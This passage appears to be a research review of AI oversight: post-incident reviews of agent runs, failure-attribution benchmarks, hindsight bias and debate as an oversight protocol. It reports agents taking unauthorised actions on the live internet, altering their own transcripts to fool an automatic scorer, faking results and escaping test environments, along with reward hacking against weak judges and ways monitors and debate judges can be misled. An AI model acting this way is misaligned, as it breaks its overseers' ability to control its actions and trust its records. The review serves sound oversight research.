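In addition to the live classifier described earlier, Anthropic now asks outside testers to verify that the sandbox is sealed before every test, confirm that each task has a solution, and give the live monitor a description of what the test allows. It also asks them to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access", because the instruction stays clear even if somebody leaves a connection open. The statement would then be false, and would give the model a reason to think the internet it has found is fake.

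On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported a separate incident in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's cybersecurity tests. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so a search for unexpected connections would not have identified this case. A reviewer would have had to check whether each action was authorised, which is harder than searching for a public address.

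### How well a search of old records works

Retrospective reviewers can find only what is in the records they are given. METR and Redwood faced this limit at OpenAI and found a way to measure it. Their first full set of about 285 transcripts came from a search for known signs of the intrusion. To check how complete the set was, they took a random sample of messages from the board and tried to find the agents that had written them. OpenAI repeated the check on about 300 messages that clearly concerned the attack and could trace only 25% of them. The set seemed to cover roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

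OpenAI then supplied a larger set, selected simply by whether an agent had used the message board at all, which brought the total to about 1,300 transcripts. In a new sample of 100 messages, the researchers traced 93 to the exact action that produced them and six to a probable author, but could not place the last one. The check worked because the board and the transcripts were separate records of the same events. Anthropic's July search seems to have had no comparable check on its list of transcripts, and the company discovered the gap only when it had to prepare records for someone else.

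Records can also be wrong. METR and Redwood's early search for deception missed that some agents had altered what their transcripts showed. A later targeted search found this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. All the cases were small and obvious tests, and the agents' stated aim was to fool the automatic scorer, not people. The researchers couldn't rule out having missed subtler changes. Many transcripts also lacked small stretches because an agent's virtual computer had restarted and lost its recent history.

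There was too much material to read by hand in the time available, so the researchers used GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the analysis, at a cost of about $400,000. The same model had powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. It made errors that took the researchers some time to catch, and it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, it described a malicious change to Hugging Face's code without making clear that the change was deceptive. The researchers saw no sign that it had lied to them, but they weren't confident they would have noticed.

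These problems are a reason to give outsiders more time and wider access. METR's agreement with Anthropic gives it an initial eight weeks, transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and interviews in which employees may share confidential information. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants all AI companies to track such incidents systematically and independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst ones. METR has collected 44 cases of misbehaviour by large developers' agents, including faked results and escapes from test environments.

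In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described four further kinds of behaviour found in a wider search, including submitting a sensitive form on a real website and working around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee. Some cases involved websites run by American government agencies, which Anthropic notified. The company says the cases it has found so far had minimal impact and were much less serious than the four incidents.

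## Finding the decisive step after a failure

Unlike a live monitor, a reviewer who reads an agent's record after a failed run knows that something went wrong and what happened after each step. Failure attribution means using this knowledge to name the step responsible, so it tests fairly directly how well reviewers recognise an early step's importance once they know the outcome. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out that ordinary software often stops with an error message at the point of failure, whereas an agent can fail silently and carry on.

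### What counts as the decisive step

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, gave the task its usual definition. Let $Z(\tau)$ be 1 if a run $\tau$ fails and 0 if it succeeds. Replace a mistaken action at step $t$ with a correct one, adjust the later steps to match, and call the result $\tau^{(t)}$. The mistake is decisive if this turns failure into success. If several mistakes are decisive, the earliest one counts:

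$$t^* = \min\{\,t : Z(\tau) = 1 \text{ and } Z(\tau^{(t)}) = 0\,\}.$$

Suppose an agent misreads a price at step 4, another uses that price in a calculation at step 9, and a third reports the wrong total at step 12. Step 4 is decisive because the definition picks out the earliest mistake that mattered. But the agent at step 9 could still have prevented the failure by checking the price, so someone designing a live monitor would also want to know the last chance to correct the error.

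The definition also requires a mistake. If a step was sensible given the information the agent had, and a later event caused the failure, that step is not a decisive error. The task therefore excludes the purest cases of delayed relevance.

Zhang and colleagues built Who&When, a collection of 184 failure logs from 127 systems in which several agents worked together on real-world questions. Some logs come from automatically assembled teams and have at most 10 steps. The others come from Magentic-One, a hand-built team of five agents, and have up to 130 steps.

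Three experts divided the logs among themselves and named the agent responsible, the decisive step and the reason. They discussed the 15% to 30% of answers they were unsure about until they all agreed, then checked one another's work. The labelling took 84 hours, about 27 minutes per log, so the task is hard for people too, even when they have the whole log and know that the run failed.

### Whole log, step by step, or halving

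Zhang and colleagues compared three ways for a model to find the decisive step. It can read the whole log and name the agent and step at once. It can read one step at a time and stop at the first one it considers a mistake. Or it can read the whole log, decide which half contains the mistake, and repeat this with the chosen half until one step remains.

With GPT-4o as the reader, the results were poor. These figures average two versions of the test, one in which the model also received the correct answer to the original question and one in which it didn't:

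| Procedure | Right agent, short logs | Right agent, long logs | Right step, short logs | Right step, long logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole log | 52.7% | 54.3% | 13.0% | 4.4% |
| Step by step | 30.6% | 33.6% | 20.4% | 7.9% |
| Halving | 37.1% | 44.0% | 20.3% | 6.9% |
| Random guess | 29.1% | 12.0% | 19.1% | 4.2% |

Naming the agent responsible for a failure is easier than finding the decisive step because there are only a few agents and each may act many times, so a model can pick the wrong step and still name the right agent. Seeing how all the agents behaved also helps, which probably explains why reading the whole log worked best for naming the agent. But in a short log, this method found the exact step less often than guessing did.

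On long logs, the whole-log reader came within five steps of the labelled step 43% of the time, compared with 34% for reading step by step and 36% for halving. It also used the fewest tokens, about 17,000 per log compared with 88,000 for stepwise reading. Using the whole log to choose an agent and then checking only that agent's steps raised exact-step accuracy on long logs to 12.3%, but used 149,000 tokens.

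Stepwise reading has trouble with long logs because one false alarm ends the search. If the decisive mistake is at step 20 and the model wrongly objects to 5% of harmless steps, it has a 38% chance of reaching that mistake ($0.95^{19}$). Halving needs far fewer decisions, but a single wrong one makes the search fail. A 64-step log takes six decisions, so a model that gets each one right 90% of the time finds the step in 53% of cases. Once the model has discarded half the log, it also can't use evidence from that half to see why a remaining step mattered.

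Zhang and colleagues write that knowing the correct answer to the original question raised accuracy in all cases, but their results show this only for naming the agent. For naming the step, accuracy was higher in three of six comparisons, unchanged in one and slightly lower in two.

### Longer records and newer models

*TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) set models the broader task of finding, locating and classifying every error in a record. The 148 records came from agents that searched for information or repaired software, and they contained 841 errors. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got both the location and the type right for 18% of errors in the search tasks and 5% in the software tasks. The software records averaged more than 600,000 tokens, too long for three of the eight models to process. Scores fell as records got longer. About 42% of the errors were faulty formatting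 or ignored instructions, which a reader can often spot without knowing what came later, so low scores here don't mainly measure delayed relevance.

Models have improved a great deal on Who&When since then. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, tested several newer ones without any special procedure. *FALAT* (2026) follows dependencies between steps to guide the search. The rows below use different prompts and sometimes different subsets of the logs, so small differences mean little:

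| Reviewer | Right step, short logs | Right step, long logs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, step by step (2025) | 20.4% | 7.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 38.8% | 18.9% |
| FALAT, best configuration | 46.0% | 29.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 52.4% | 35.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 46.0% | 39.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 50.8% | 35.7% |

Zheng and colleagues describe the newer commercial models as only modestly better than small open ones on the long logs. That seems too harsh, since the best small model in the same comparison scored 10.7%. However, their percentages fit a test set of 28 long logs, so Opus 4.8's lead over Opus 5 would be a single log. The newer models also still name the right agent more often than the right step. Opus 5 named the right agent in 82.1% of the long logs. None of these tests included the strongest models of late 2026.

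In *DeFA*, Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) reran the three original procedures with GLM-5.2, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max. Halving the log was now the most accurate way to find the exact step, at 31.5% to 37.5%, compared with 22% to 27% for reading step by step and 15% to 18% for reading the whole log. The earlier advantage of reading step by step therefore seems to have been specific to the 2025 models.

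Their own system, DeFA, reached 52.7% over all the logs. It first maps which steps use information from earlier ones, then looks for suspicious steps and traces where each problem came from and how it was handled in later steps. In one log, an agent retrieved a table of film rankings at step 12, another overlooked one film in it at step 16, and the total given at step 19 was five films instead of six. DeFA correctly chose step 16, because the table from step 12 contained the overlooked film.

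DeFA also splits long logs into chunks. Because the run is over, it can examine each chunk with summaries of all the others, including later ones, whereas Wu and colleagues' book summariser received only earlier context. Removing the split lowered accuracy to 44.6%. Withholding the traced connections from the final decision lowered it to 40.2%, even though the model still had the same candidate steps and their contents. So recognising a decisive step seems to depend a good deal on knowing which later steps used it.

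Long logs are still difficult. In 2025, the scores of all three procedures fell to nearly zero on logs of 93 to 130 steps. DeFA scored 45.8% on logs of 11 to 32 steps and 17.2% on logs of 33 to 130 steps.

Exact-step scores can understate how useful an answer is. In *VERSE* (2026), a reviewer tested on 1,354 records with a planted fault named the exact step 36.9% of the time. When the fault was that the agent had stopped too soon, the reviewer chose the message immediately after the fault in all 169 cases and was marked wrong each time. On Who&When, DeepSeek-V4-Pro came within three steps of the labelled one 72.8% of the time when given the whole log, slightly better than DeFA with the same model. That may be close enough for a person who can read the seven steps in that range in a few minutes.

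### Errors that look wrong by themselves

Some recent scores are much higher because researchers planted the errors. *ReCast* (2026) reports that Who&When Pro's creators made 12,326 failed runs by inserting an error into a successful run and keeping the result only if it then failed. This labels the decisive step with more certainty than asking experts what would have happened. On 300 of these runs, DeFA identified the right step 80.3% of the time.

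In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) trained a simple word-counting classifier that looked at each step's reasoning separately. In the two systems whose agents recorded their reasoning, it found the planted error in 95% and 100% of runs. GPT-4.1, which read the whole record, found it in 58.8% of runs in the second system. The planted step may state its mistake plainly, or its wording may carry traces of its insertion. Either way, a reviewer who sees only one chunk at a time could catch these errors, so we can learn little about delayed relevance from such scores.

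In another collection, the audit found a different result for failures that arose naturally. It counted how often a reviewer's first alarm fell on the labelled turn. A classifier that read only the current turn flagged that turn first in 65.7% of planted failures but 20.0% of natural ones. GPT-4.1, which could also read the earlier turns, did so in 48.1% of planted failures and 54.5% of natural ones. This suggests that earlier context matters more for natural errors, although there were only 55 of them, mostly from one kind of task.

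Labels can also make a model appear to hold more information than it does. Zheng and colleagues trained small classifiers on models' internal activity and often recovered the right step when the model itself gave a wrong answer. For one model, accuracy on short logs rose from 12.7% to 47.6%. They conclude that models hold information that their answers don't reveal. But the classifiers were trained on labelled examples, so they may partly have learned what labelled steps tend to look like. A similar classifier in Xu and Gao's audit found 77.8% of planted errors and 30.9% of natural ones.

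### How the outcome changes what people think they could have seen

Reviewers can also make the opposite mistake of seeing an early sign as clearer than it was. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003) reprints the standard experiments from 1975. Students in Israel read 150-word accounts of unfamiliar events, such as a war between Britain and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. Some read only the account. Others also received a supposed ending, which varied by group. All then estimated how likely each of four endings had been, given the account.

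Students rated each ending as more likely if they believed it had happened. The increase averaged 10.8 percentage points over 24 comparisons. In one group, students who didn't know the result gave a British victory a 33.8% chance, while those who thought the British had won gave it 57.2%.

The ending also changed which details the students thought mattered. On a seven-point scale, one group of students rated the relevance of the statement that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses" at 4.28 without an ending, 5.78 after reading of a British victory and 4.11 after a Gurkha victory. A reviewer who goes back over an agent's run makes much the same judgement about each step.

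Fischhoff acknowledges that learning an outcome can be a good reason to change an estimate, so in the second experiment he asked 80 students to answer as if they didn't know the ending. Their estimates were still 9.2 points higher on average. In the third, 94 students guessed how students who hadn't been told the ending had answered, and those who knew an ending overestimated by 8.7 points. So asking an investigator to set the outcome aside, or to imagine what the people on duty thought, may not help much.

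FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* lists three attempts to replicate the study, of which one succeeded and two failed. The successful one, by Chen and colleagues in 2021, repeated the second experiment with 890 participants. AI reviewers may have the same bias. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) cites a study in which outcomes shifted language models' judgements of medical timelines.

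### Signals and noise before Pearl Harbor

Fischhoff's research on hindsight bias drew on Roberta Wohlstetter's 1962 history of the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor. In a note excerpted in Safari Books Online's *Hindsight bias*, he credits the book with showing how the bias led people to blame the naval commander, Husband Kimmel, and President Roosevelt for missing signals buried in noise.

Wohlstetter calls evidence that pointed to the coming attack a signal, and evidence that pointed elsewhere noise. The book's publisher, Stanford University Press, says Washington could predict most of Japan's diplomatic moves and military deployments in 1941. But different agencies held different pieces of the evidence about the attack. Bureaucracy delayed some of it, and secrecy rules kept some from the people who needed it. Other evidence suggested that Japan would advance south or into Siberia. Some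 of these problems came from missing context, and better sharing could have reduced them, but sharing everything would also have passed on the noise.

"After the event, of course, a signal is always crystal clear," Wohlstetter wrote, in a passage that Fischhoff quotes. An invented example shows why. Suppose a certain kind of message appears before 80% of attacks and also on 5% of ordinary days, and that an attack follows one day in a thousand. Someone who sees the message should put the chance of an attack at

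$$\frac{0.001 \times 0.8}{0.001 \times 0.8 + 0.999 \times 0.05} \approx 1.6\%.$$

An investigator who studies only the days before attacks will find the message four times out of five and may wonder how anyone ignored it. To judge the message fairly, the investigator also has to look at ordinary days. The same applies to the notes that agents left on OpenAI's server in mid-May 2026.

Fischhoff's design suggests mixing the record up to the disputed step with similar extracts from runs that went well, and giving them all to reviewers who don't know how any of the runs ended. If the reviewers can't pick out the run that failed, the people on duty probably couldn't have either.

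### From failed logs to live oversight

Every log in Who&When comes from a failed run, so it can't test whether a model would raise a false alarm about a successful one. Even a perfect attribution score wouldn't show that a monitor could have flagged the decisive step in time. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentForesight*, argue that a method built for attribution after a failure can't simply be reused for live monitoring, where a reviewer must decide at every step whether there is anything to find. They assembled about 2,300 successful and failed runs for training and testing live reviewers.

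*CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) came closer to measuring what the rest of the record adds. It tested methods for predicting whether a run would fail, using either the record so far or the complete record. On one set of coding tasks, the best AUC was 0.818 during the run and 0.850 afterwards. On a set of tool-use tasks, it was 0.645 during the run and 0.665 afterwards. The scores during the run are averages over several stages, apparently including the end, so these gaps understate the difference the rest of the record makes. The low scores on the tool-use tasks may reflect weak methods or too little evidence in the record.

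Attribution can still help with the next run. Zhang, Yin and colleagues found that although their three procedures were often wrong about individual long logs, each correctly identified the agent that caused the most failures overall. An operator could use this to decide where to add a check. Deng and colleagues fed DeFA's diagnoses into a system that improves the written instructions for agents working on spreadsheets. On new tasks, the agents' success rate was 6 to 15 percentage points higher than with the system's original failure analysis. If the next failure is similar, operators can watch for a step whose importance nobody recognised the first time.

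## Debate between AI systems before a judge

Someone who reviews a long record alone has to notice that page 300 changes the meaning of page 12. Debate gives this job to two AI systems that have read the whole record and argue for opposing answers before a judge who hasn't. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed debate in *AI safety via debate* as a way to train AI systems on tasks that people can't judge without help.

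### How a debate narrows a dispute

Debate is a zero-sum game in which both debaters receive a question and state their answers. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed number, and the judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information.

In the paper's example, Alice and Bob debate where someone should go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska, and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. Neither has to discuss the beaches or the weather in February. Because each statement responds to the one before it, the judge ultimately only has to decide whether the passport will arrive in time, which is much easier than comparing two holidays.

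A complete argument would cover every point and every possible reply. A debate follows only one sequence of points and replies, but that sequence is informative because an opponent with a better objection would have used it. This works only if lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues call this their central claim, and say that only experiments can show whether it holds in a particular setting.

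They also offer a mathematical argument. Let the judge be a program $H$ that can quickly check a question $q$ and a short exchange of statements $x_0, x_1, x_2$ and so on. Alice can win if

$$\exists x_0 \, \forall x_1 \, \exists x_2 \cdots \; H(q, x_0, x_1, x_2, \ldots) = 1.$$

In words, she has an opening statement that leaves her an answer to whatever Bob replies, and so on until the judge accepts her case. If longer questions get proportionately longer debates, formulas like this cover every problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. Without an opponent, the same judge could settle only questions whose answers are quick to check. The proof assumes that both debaters play perfectly, however much computation this requires.

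The result still holds if the judge can follow only a few statements at a time. An amateur can judge a game of Go by checking that each move was legal and counting the final score. So in theory, a judge can see as little at a time as a chunked reviewer does, as long as the debaters see everything. Irving and colleagues thought that people limited in this way might make more mistakes.

The only formal experiment in "AI Safety via Debate" used pictures of handwritten digits. A judging program saw six pixels of each picture. With six random pixels, it named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When an honest debater and a liar took turns choosing the pixels, the judge sided with the honest one 88.9% of the time. These percentages aren't strictly comparable, because the judge chose among ten digits in the first case and between two in the second. The liar had to commit to one wrong digit in advance.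 Without that rule, the honest debater won only 74.4% of the time.

### The missing clock as a debate

Suppose a judge who hasn't read the mystery with the missing hall clock has to decide whether the guest heard the clock strike. One debater says yes and quotes the guest's statement. The other says no and puts the housekeeper's remark about the repair next to that statement. The first debater replies that the clock must have been back by then, and the second asks for a sentence that shows this.

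The judge now only has to decide whether the clock had returned. If the book mentions its return, the first debater could win with a single quotation, so failing to produce one is evidence that the book contains no such passage. The judge never had to remember the housekeeper or guess that clocks would matter.

For this to work, at least one debater has to know about the link. A debater that has read only a summary of chapter two will be no more help than the summary. An informed debater also needs a reason to mention the clock, such as winning the debate by doing so. If both debaters were rewarded when the judge approved the work, neither would have a reason to bring up an early step that might count against it. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters when both seem honest, but warned that the two could then collude on consistent lies.

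Debate also depends on someone asking a question to which the clock is relevant. A debate about whether chapter two is well written could go on at length without anyone mentioning the repair. Debaters can find the passages that bear on a question, but a reviewer with no reason to doubt the guest may never ask for a debate.

### Debate and the three causes of late significance

Debate works best when the missing context already exists somewhere else. When the source is too big for the judge, Irving and colleagues let the debaters reveal small parts of it, provided they can't fake what they reveal. In GitHub's example of an agent that adds a helper function the repository already has, a debater arguing against the change could show the judge both functions.

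Accumulation is harder because no single quotation proves the point. One late train doesn't show that a railway is unreliable, and forty quotations might be more than the judge can take in. The paper proposes that one debater state a total and the other challenge it. Suppose Alice says that 40 trains were late in 60 days and Bob says that fewer were. Alice has to give a figure for each half of the period, and the two must add up to 40. If her total is too high, at least one of the halves is too high, and Bob picks that half to dispute. After six such halvings, they are arguing about a single day, which the judge can look up. A disputed count over a 10,000-step trajectory would take 14 halvings.

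This works for counting because the judge only has to add. Irving and colleagues say it isn't clear that the method gives the right outcome when the evidence combines in a more complicated way. The slow growth of resentment in a novel is probably such a case, since the first and second halves of a marriage can each look tolerable when read separately. For arguments built on several weak signs, they suggest that debaters state their confidence in each one, so that an opponent can attack a weak sign only if the debater has overstated their confidence in it. But they add that people often find probabilistic arguments hard to judge.

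If the decisive fact doesn't exist yet, neither debater can quote it. The paper compares this to arguing over whether a coin landed heads when nobody will ever reveal it. In week two of the serial, the debaters could discuss how likely the clock is to matter, but an honest debate should probably end with both admitting that they can't tell. The paper recommends that judges reward a debater who admits ignorance and can justify it. When an AI system acts in the world, it can choose each action only after taking the previous one, so the paper also proposes a separate debate for each action. The debate about an early action therefore happens before the later events that would give the action its meaning.

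### The first experiments on long stories

Researchers have tested debate mostly on QuALITY, a set of hard multiple-choice questions about stories of around 5,000 words. The stories are much shorter than a novel or a long agent run, but too long for a judge to read in a minute or two.

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired writers to read stories and argue for either a right or a wrong answer to questions about them, supporting each argument with one to three short quotations. They then gave 194 judges 90 seconds with each story. Some judges saw only the story, some also saw the quotations, and some saw the story, the quotations and the arguments. The quotations made judges more accurate. Adding the arguments didn't improve accuracy further, and a quarter of the judges who answered a survey said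 they mistrusted the arguments.

For delayed relevance, this result is less discouraging than the paper's title suggests, because the useful part was having someone who knew the whole story pick out the passages that mattered. A judge who sees the housekeeper's remark beside the guest's statement may not need a written argument as well.

The obvious objection was that the writers hadn't answered one another, so Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) added a round of counter-arguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*. They chose 16 judges who had done well in a pilot and gave them up to five minutes per judgement. With the story and quotations alone, judges were right 74.8% of the time and wrong 17.5%, and abstained on the rest. With arguments and counter-arguments as well, they were right 72.2% of the time and wrong 20.7%, a difference that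 wasn't statistically significant. When the researchers raised the penalty for wrong answers, judges abstained more often and the arguments again made no significant difference.

One of these debates was about the main concern of an alien ship. The right answer was delivering its passengers unharmed to its masters, and the wrong answer was delivering them unharmed to bounty hunters. The writer defending the wrong answer argued that the masters were probably bounty hunters, since they wanted their captives undamaged. The other writer pointed out that the story never mentions bounty hunters. No quotation could prove this, though one that mentioned bounty hunters would have disproved it.

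### Later experiments and why debate began to help

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) got a positive result with the same collection in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. Their judges could see only the parts of the story that the debaters quoted. The debaters were people, mostly from New York University's debating team, and each debate went on until the judge ended it. The researchers compared debate with consultancy, in which the judge questions a single adviser who argues for the wrong answer half the time.

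Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. The debates were about a third shorter than the consultancies and revealed only 3.5% of the story on average. The researchers had picked questions that needed more than a sentence or two of context. Their display listed quotations in the order they appear in the story, so if a debater quoted an early passage late in the argument, the judge could still see that it came first.

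Judges' accuracy depends heavily on the debaters. In 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater failed to present important evidence when it was needed, though this percentage is rough because there were only about 25 such debates. In consultancies, the most common cause of mistakes, at 52%, was that the judge couldn't get the key evidence out of a dishonest adviser. Having an opponent makes it harder to withhold a passage, but only if the opponent thinks of that passage.

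GPT-4 was a poor debater in the same study. It quoted much less new evidence than people did, and 35% of what it quoted in debates was repetition. With GPT-4 in both roles, debate did no better than consultancy.

AI debaters did better the next year. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and another model chose the most persuasive. Each debate had three rounds, and a tool marked every quotation that matched the story word for word. AI judges reached 76% accuracy, compared with 48% when they had only the question. Human judges reached 88%, compared with 60%.

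| Study | Debaters | Judge's access to the story | Accuracy in comparison group | Accuracy with debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, two rounds | People | Up to 5 minutes | 74.8% (quotations, no arguments) | 72.2% |
| Michael and colleagues | People | Quotations only | 74% (consultancy) | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | Quotations only | 80% (consultancy) | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues, AI judges | GPT-4-Turbo | Quotations only | 54% (consultancy) | 76% |
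| Khan and colleagues, human judges | GPT-4-Turbo | Quotations only | 78% (consultancy) | 88% |

Khan and colleagues also found that choosing more persuasive arguments made judges more accurate in debates but less accurate in consultancies. Debaters gained more from this when arguing for the right answer. Human judges again erred most often because the honest side made a weak case, usually by choosing poor quotations. The researchers expected the method to fail without verified quotations, because a dishonest debater could then invent a different story.

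Michael and colleagues give several reasons why their result differed from the earlier ones. Their debates had no fixed length, so debaters always had to expect another reply, and their judges could ask questions but couldn't read the story. The questions probably mattered least, since Khan and colleagues found that human judges were equally accurate whether or not they could intervene. Unlimited length can't be essential, because Khan's debates stopped after three rounds. The judges' access to the story probably explains the most, since a judge who can skim it for five minutes already has a decent chance of finding the answer, while one who can't open it depends entirely on the debaters. The comparison groups also differed. Consultancy, in which the adviser is wrong half the time, is easier to beat than a set of honest quotations.

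*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested this explanation more broadly, with 128 questions from each of nine collections and AI systems in every role. Judges did better with debate than with consultancy throughout. On questions about an article that only the debaters could see, judges also did better with debate than when they answered alone, but not better than when they received the article. On mathematics, logic and general knowledge, where the debaters had no hidden information, judges weaker than the debaters did little or no better with debate than alone.

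Much of the early gain therefore came from finding evidence, not from reasoning better about it. This is disappointing for anyone who hopes to supervise a system that reasons better than its judge. It matters less for chunked review, where the reviewer may reason well but lack the right page. But if the reviewer's model can read the whole text, it is probably best to try that first. In Khan and colleagues' study, GPT-4-Turbo got 92.5% right when it read the story itself and 75.6% when it judged debates. These stories are too short to show how the comparison would come out at a million tokens.

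### Code, mathematics and newer judges

By 2026, researchers were testing debate on tasks where the judge has all the evidence but may still miss an error. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) used 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles. One model proposed a solution, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. In the comparison condition, the proposer argued for its own solution without a critic.

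The critic helped in three of five pairings of debater and judge. In those three, it raised the judge's macro-F1, a score that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers, by 7 to 16 percentage points, mostly because judges accepted fewer wrong solutions. In the other two pairings, critics were no better than the judges at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judges tended to repeat the critic's opinion without checking it. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, as the paper acknowledges, but it makes sense that a critic would help when it is more accurate than the judge and the judge checks its claims. If a critic says that a line of code fails on a certain input, for example, the judge has to try that input to find out whether the critic is right.

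Removing the later rounds made no measurable difference, so a single critique produced nearly all of the debate's effect. This would help a reviewer who wants to know whether an earlier change affects the present one, since one well-chosen objection would take little effort to obtain. However, the problems were self-contained, so the critic never had to search years of changes for the one that mattered.

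Debate may have more value in training. A model that learns from an AI judge's scores tends to exploit the judge's blind spots. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as judge. When the judge saw only the solution, the judge's scores rose while the solutions got worse. When the judge also saw a critique by the same Gemini model in an opposing role, it stayed accurate for much longer. The trained model's peak accuracy was 74.7% with debate and 72.6% without, compared with 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers.

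Kenton and colleagues had to limit critiques to 150 words. In early trials without a limit, critiques grew longer and longer, and the critic won almost every time because the judge was biased towards length. They accept that a short limit can keep a critic from explaining a subtle point. A link between two distant steps may well be such a point, because the judge needs both steps and some account of what happened in between. They say debate would be useful for summarising coding agents' trajectories, but they didn't test it on that task.

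The choice of judge still makes a large difference. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports five experiments with 507 people and more than 40 experiments with AI models, all on scientific and technological discoveries. People corrected their judgements after debates, but AI judges did so less reliably. In one condition, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although the fall could be due to chance.

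None of these experiments used the record of a long agent run. The 2026 review *Trustworthy Agentic AI* describes the evidence for debate as mainly theoretical and says it is too early to rank debate against other methods for agents in production. Bodkin and colleagues know of no documented case of a leading AI company using such a protocol in production.

### Monitors that discuss an agent's record

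A related method, with no opposing sides and no judge, has been tried on agent records. In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026) let three small models (Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5-nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite) discuss a question and try to agree.

In one of the four studies, the models acted as monitors for 50 completed trajectories of office work. In 25 of these, the agent was also pursuing a hidden harmful goal. Each monitor read a full trajectory and gave it a suspicion score from 0 to 10. Groups of three monitors then exchanged messages of about seven words for up to ten rounds, until they agreed on a score. Each trajectory received 18 individual scores and six group scores.

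The group scores were closer to the truth than the averaged individual scores in 19 of the 25 harmful cases. The harmless trajectories are fairly good evidence that the groups had not just become more suspicious of everything, which would have produced the same result. The highest average score for any harmless trajectory was 2.7 before discussion and 2.8 after. But there were only 25 harmless trajectories, so the absence of false alarms is still compatible with an underlying false-positive rate as high as 11% ($0.89^{25} \approx 0.05$).

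Discussion may have helped because one monitor noticed something the others had missed. The paper doesn't isolate this effect, but two of its other results are consistent with it. In its separate studies on counting objects in photographs and reviewing scientific papers, groups made up of three copies of the same model gained nothing from discussion. The best model also varied by task, with Google's the most accurate at counting and the least accurate at monitoring. Claude alone did about as well at monitoring as the groups did, so an operator who already knew which monitor was best could have skipped the discussion.

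Every monitor read the whole trajectory after it had ended, so the study doesn't show whether reviewers with different chunks could identify a pattern through discussion. The trajectories were also only 5,000 to 10,000 tokens long. Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues warn that discussing the much longer records of current agents could be too expensive.

In their last study, the models forecast group winners and knockout matches before each round of the 2026 football World Cup, 44 events in all. Forecasts made after discussion were more accurate than the average of the individual forecasts in 31 of the 44, and about as accurate as betting market prices. Weak models can therefore make useful forecasts when somebody gives them a definite question, which the reviewer of the serial in week two doesn't have.

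### Arguments with an error that nobody can find

In debates about stories, a dishonest debater usually has to misrepresent a particular passage, which an opponent can quote. In 2020, Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* described a case where this doesn't work. In debates they ran between people, largely on physics puzzles, a dishonest debater could often present a long argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate, even though both knew the conclusion was false. Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated-arguments problem.

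A simple illustration uses RSA-2048, a number with 617 digits. Mathematicians can show that it is the product of smaller primes without knowing what those primes are. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that it has no such factors, because there are none below a certain size and none above it. At least one of these statements is false. But an opponent who could always tell which one could use that ability to find the factors, and such numbers are useful in cryptography because their factors are so hard to find. So the honest debater can only insist that there is an error somewhere.

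The dishonest debater can say the same about the honest argument. The judge then sees two complicated arguments, and for each, one debater says it is probably sound and the other says it probably contains a mistake. Checking a few steps doesn't help much. If one of 1,000 steps is wrong and the judge checks 50 at random, the judge has a 5% chance of finding it. Barnes and Christiano didn't think the example with primes would fool a judge in practice, because the two arguments look so different, but they found no reliable way to tell the physics arguments apart.

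They concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if it is short enough for someone to find a single error, or if it still holds with a few errors in it. If there is time to check every step, the debaters might as well write out their whole arguments and have someone else check them.

Michael and colleagues didn't find this to be a significant problem in their debates, which makes sense when the answer depends on a few quotable passages. Long agent runs seem more prone to it. A debater may be sure that an agent's final result is wrong without knowing which of several hundred steps caused the error. AI reviewers that look for the decisive step in a failed run have the same difficulty.

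Barnes and Christiano solved a smaller problem within debate that resembles delayed relevance. A debater can make a vague statement early on and choose its meaning later, when one meaning has become more convenient. To prevent this, they save a copy of the debater when it makes the statement. The opponent can question that copy later, and because the copy has no access to the argument since then, it can't adjust its answer to the point now in dispute.

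### Prover-estimator debate

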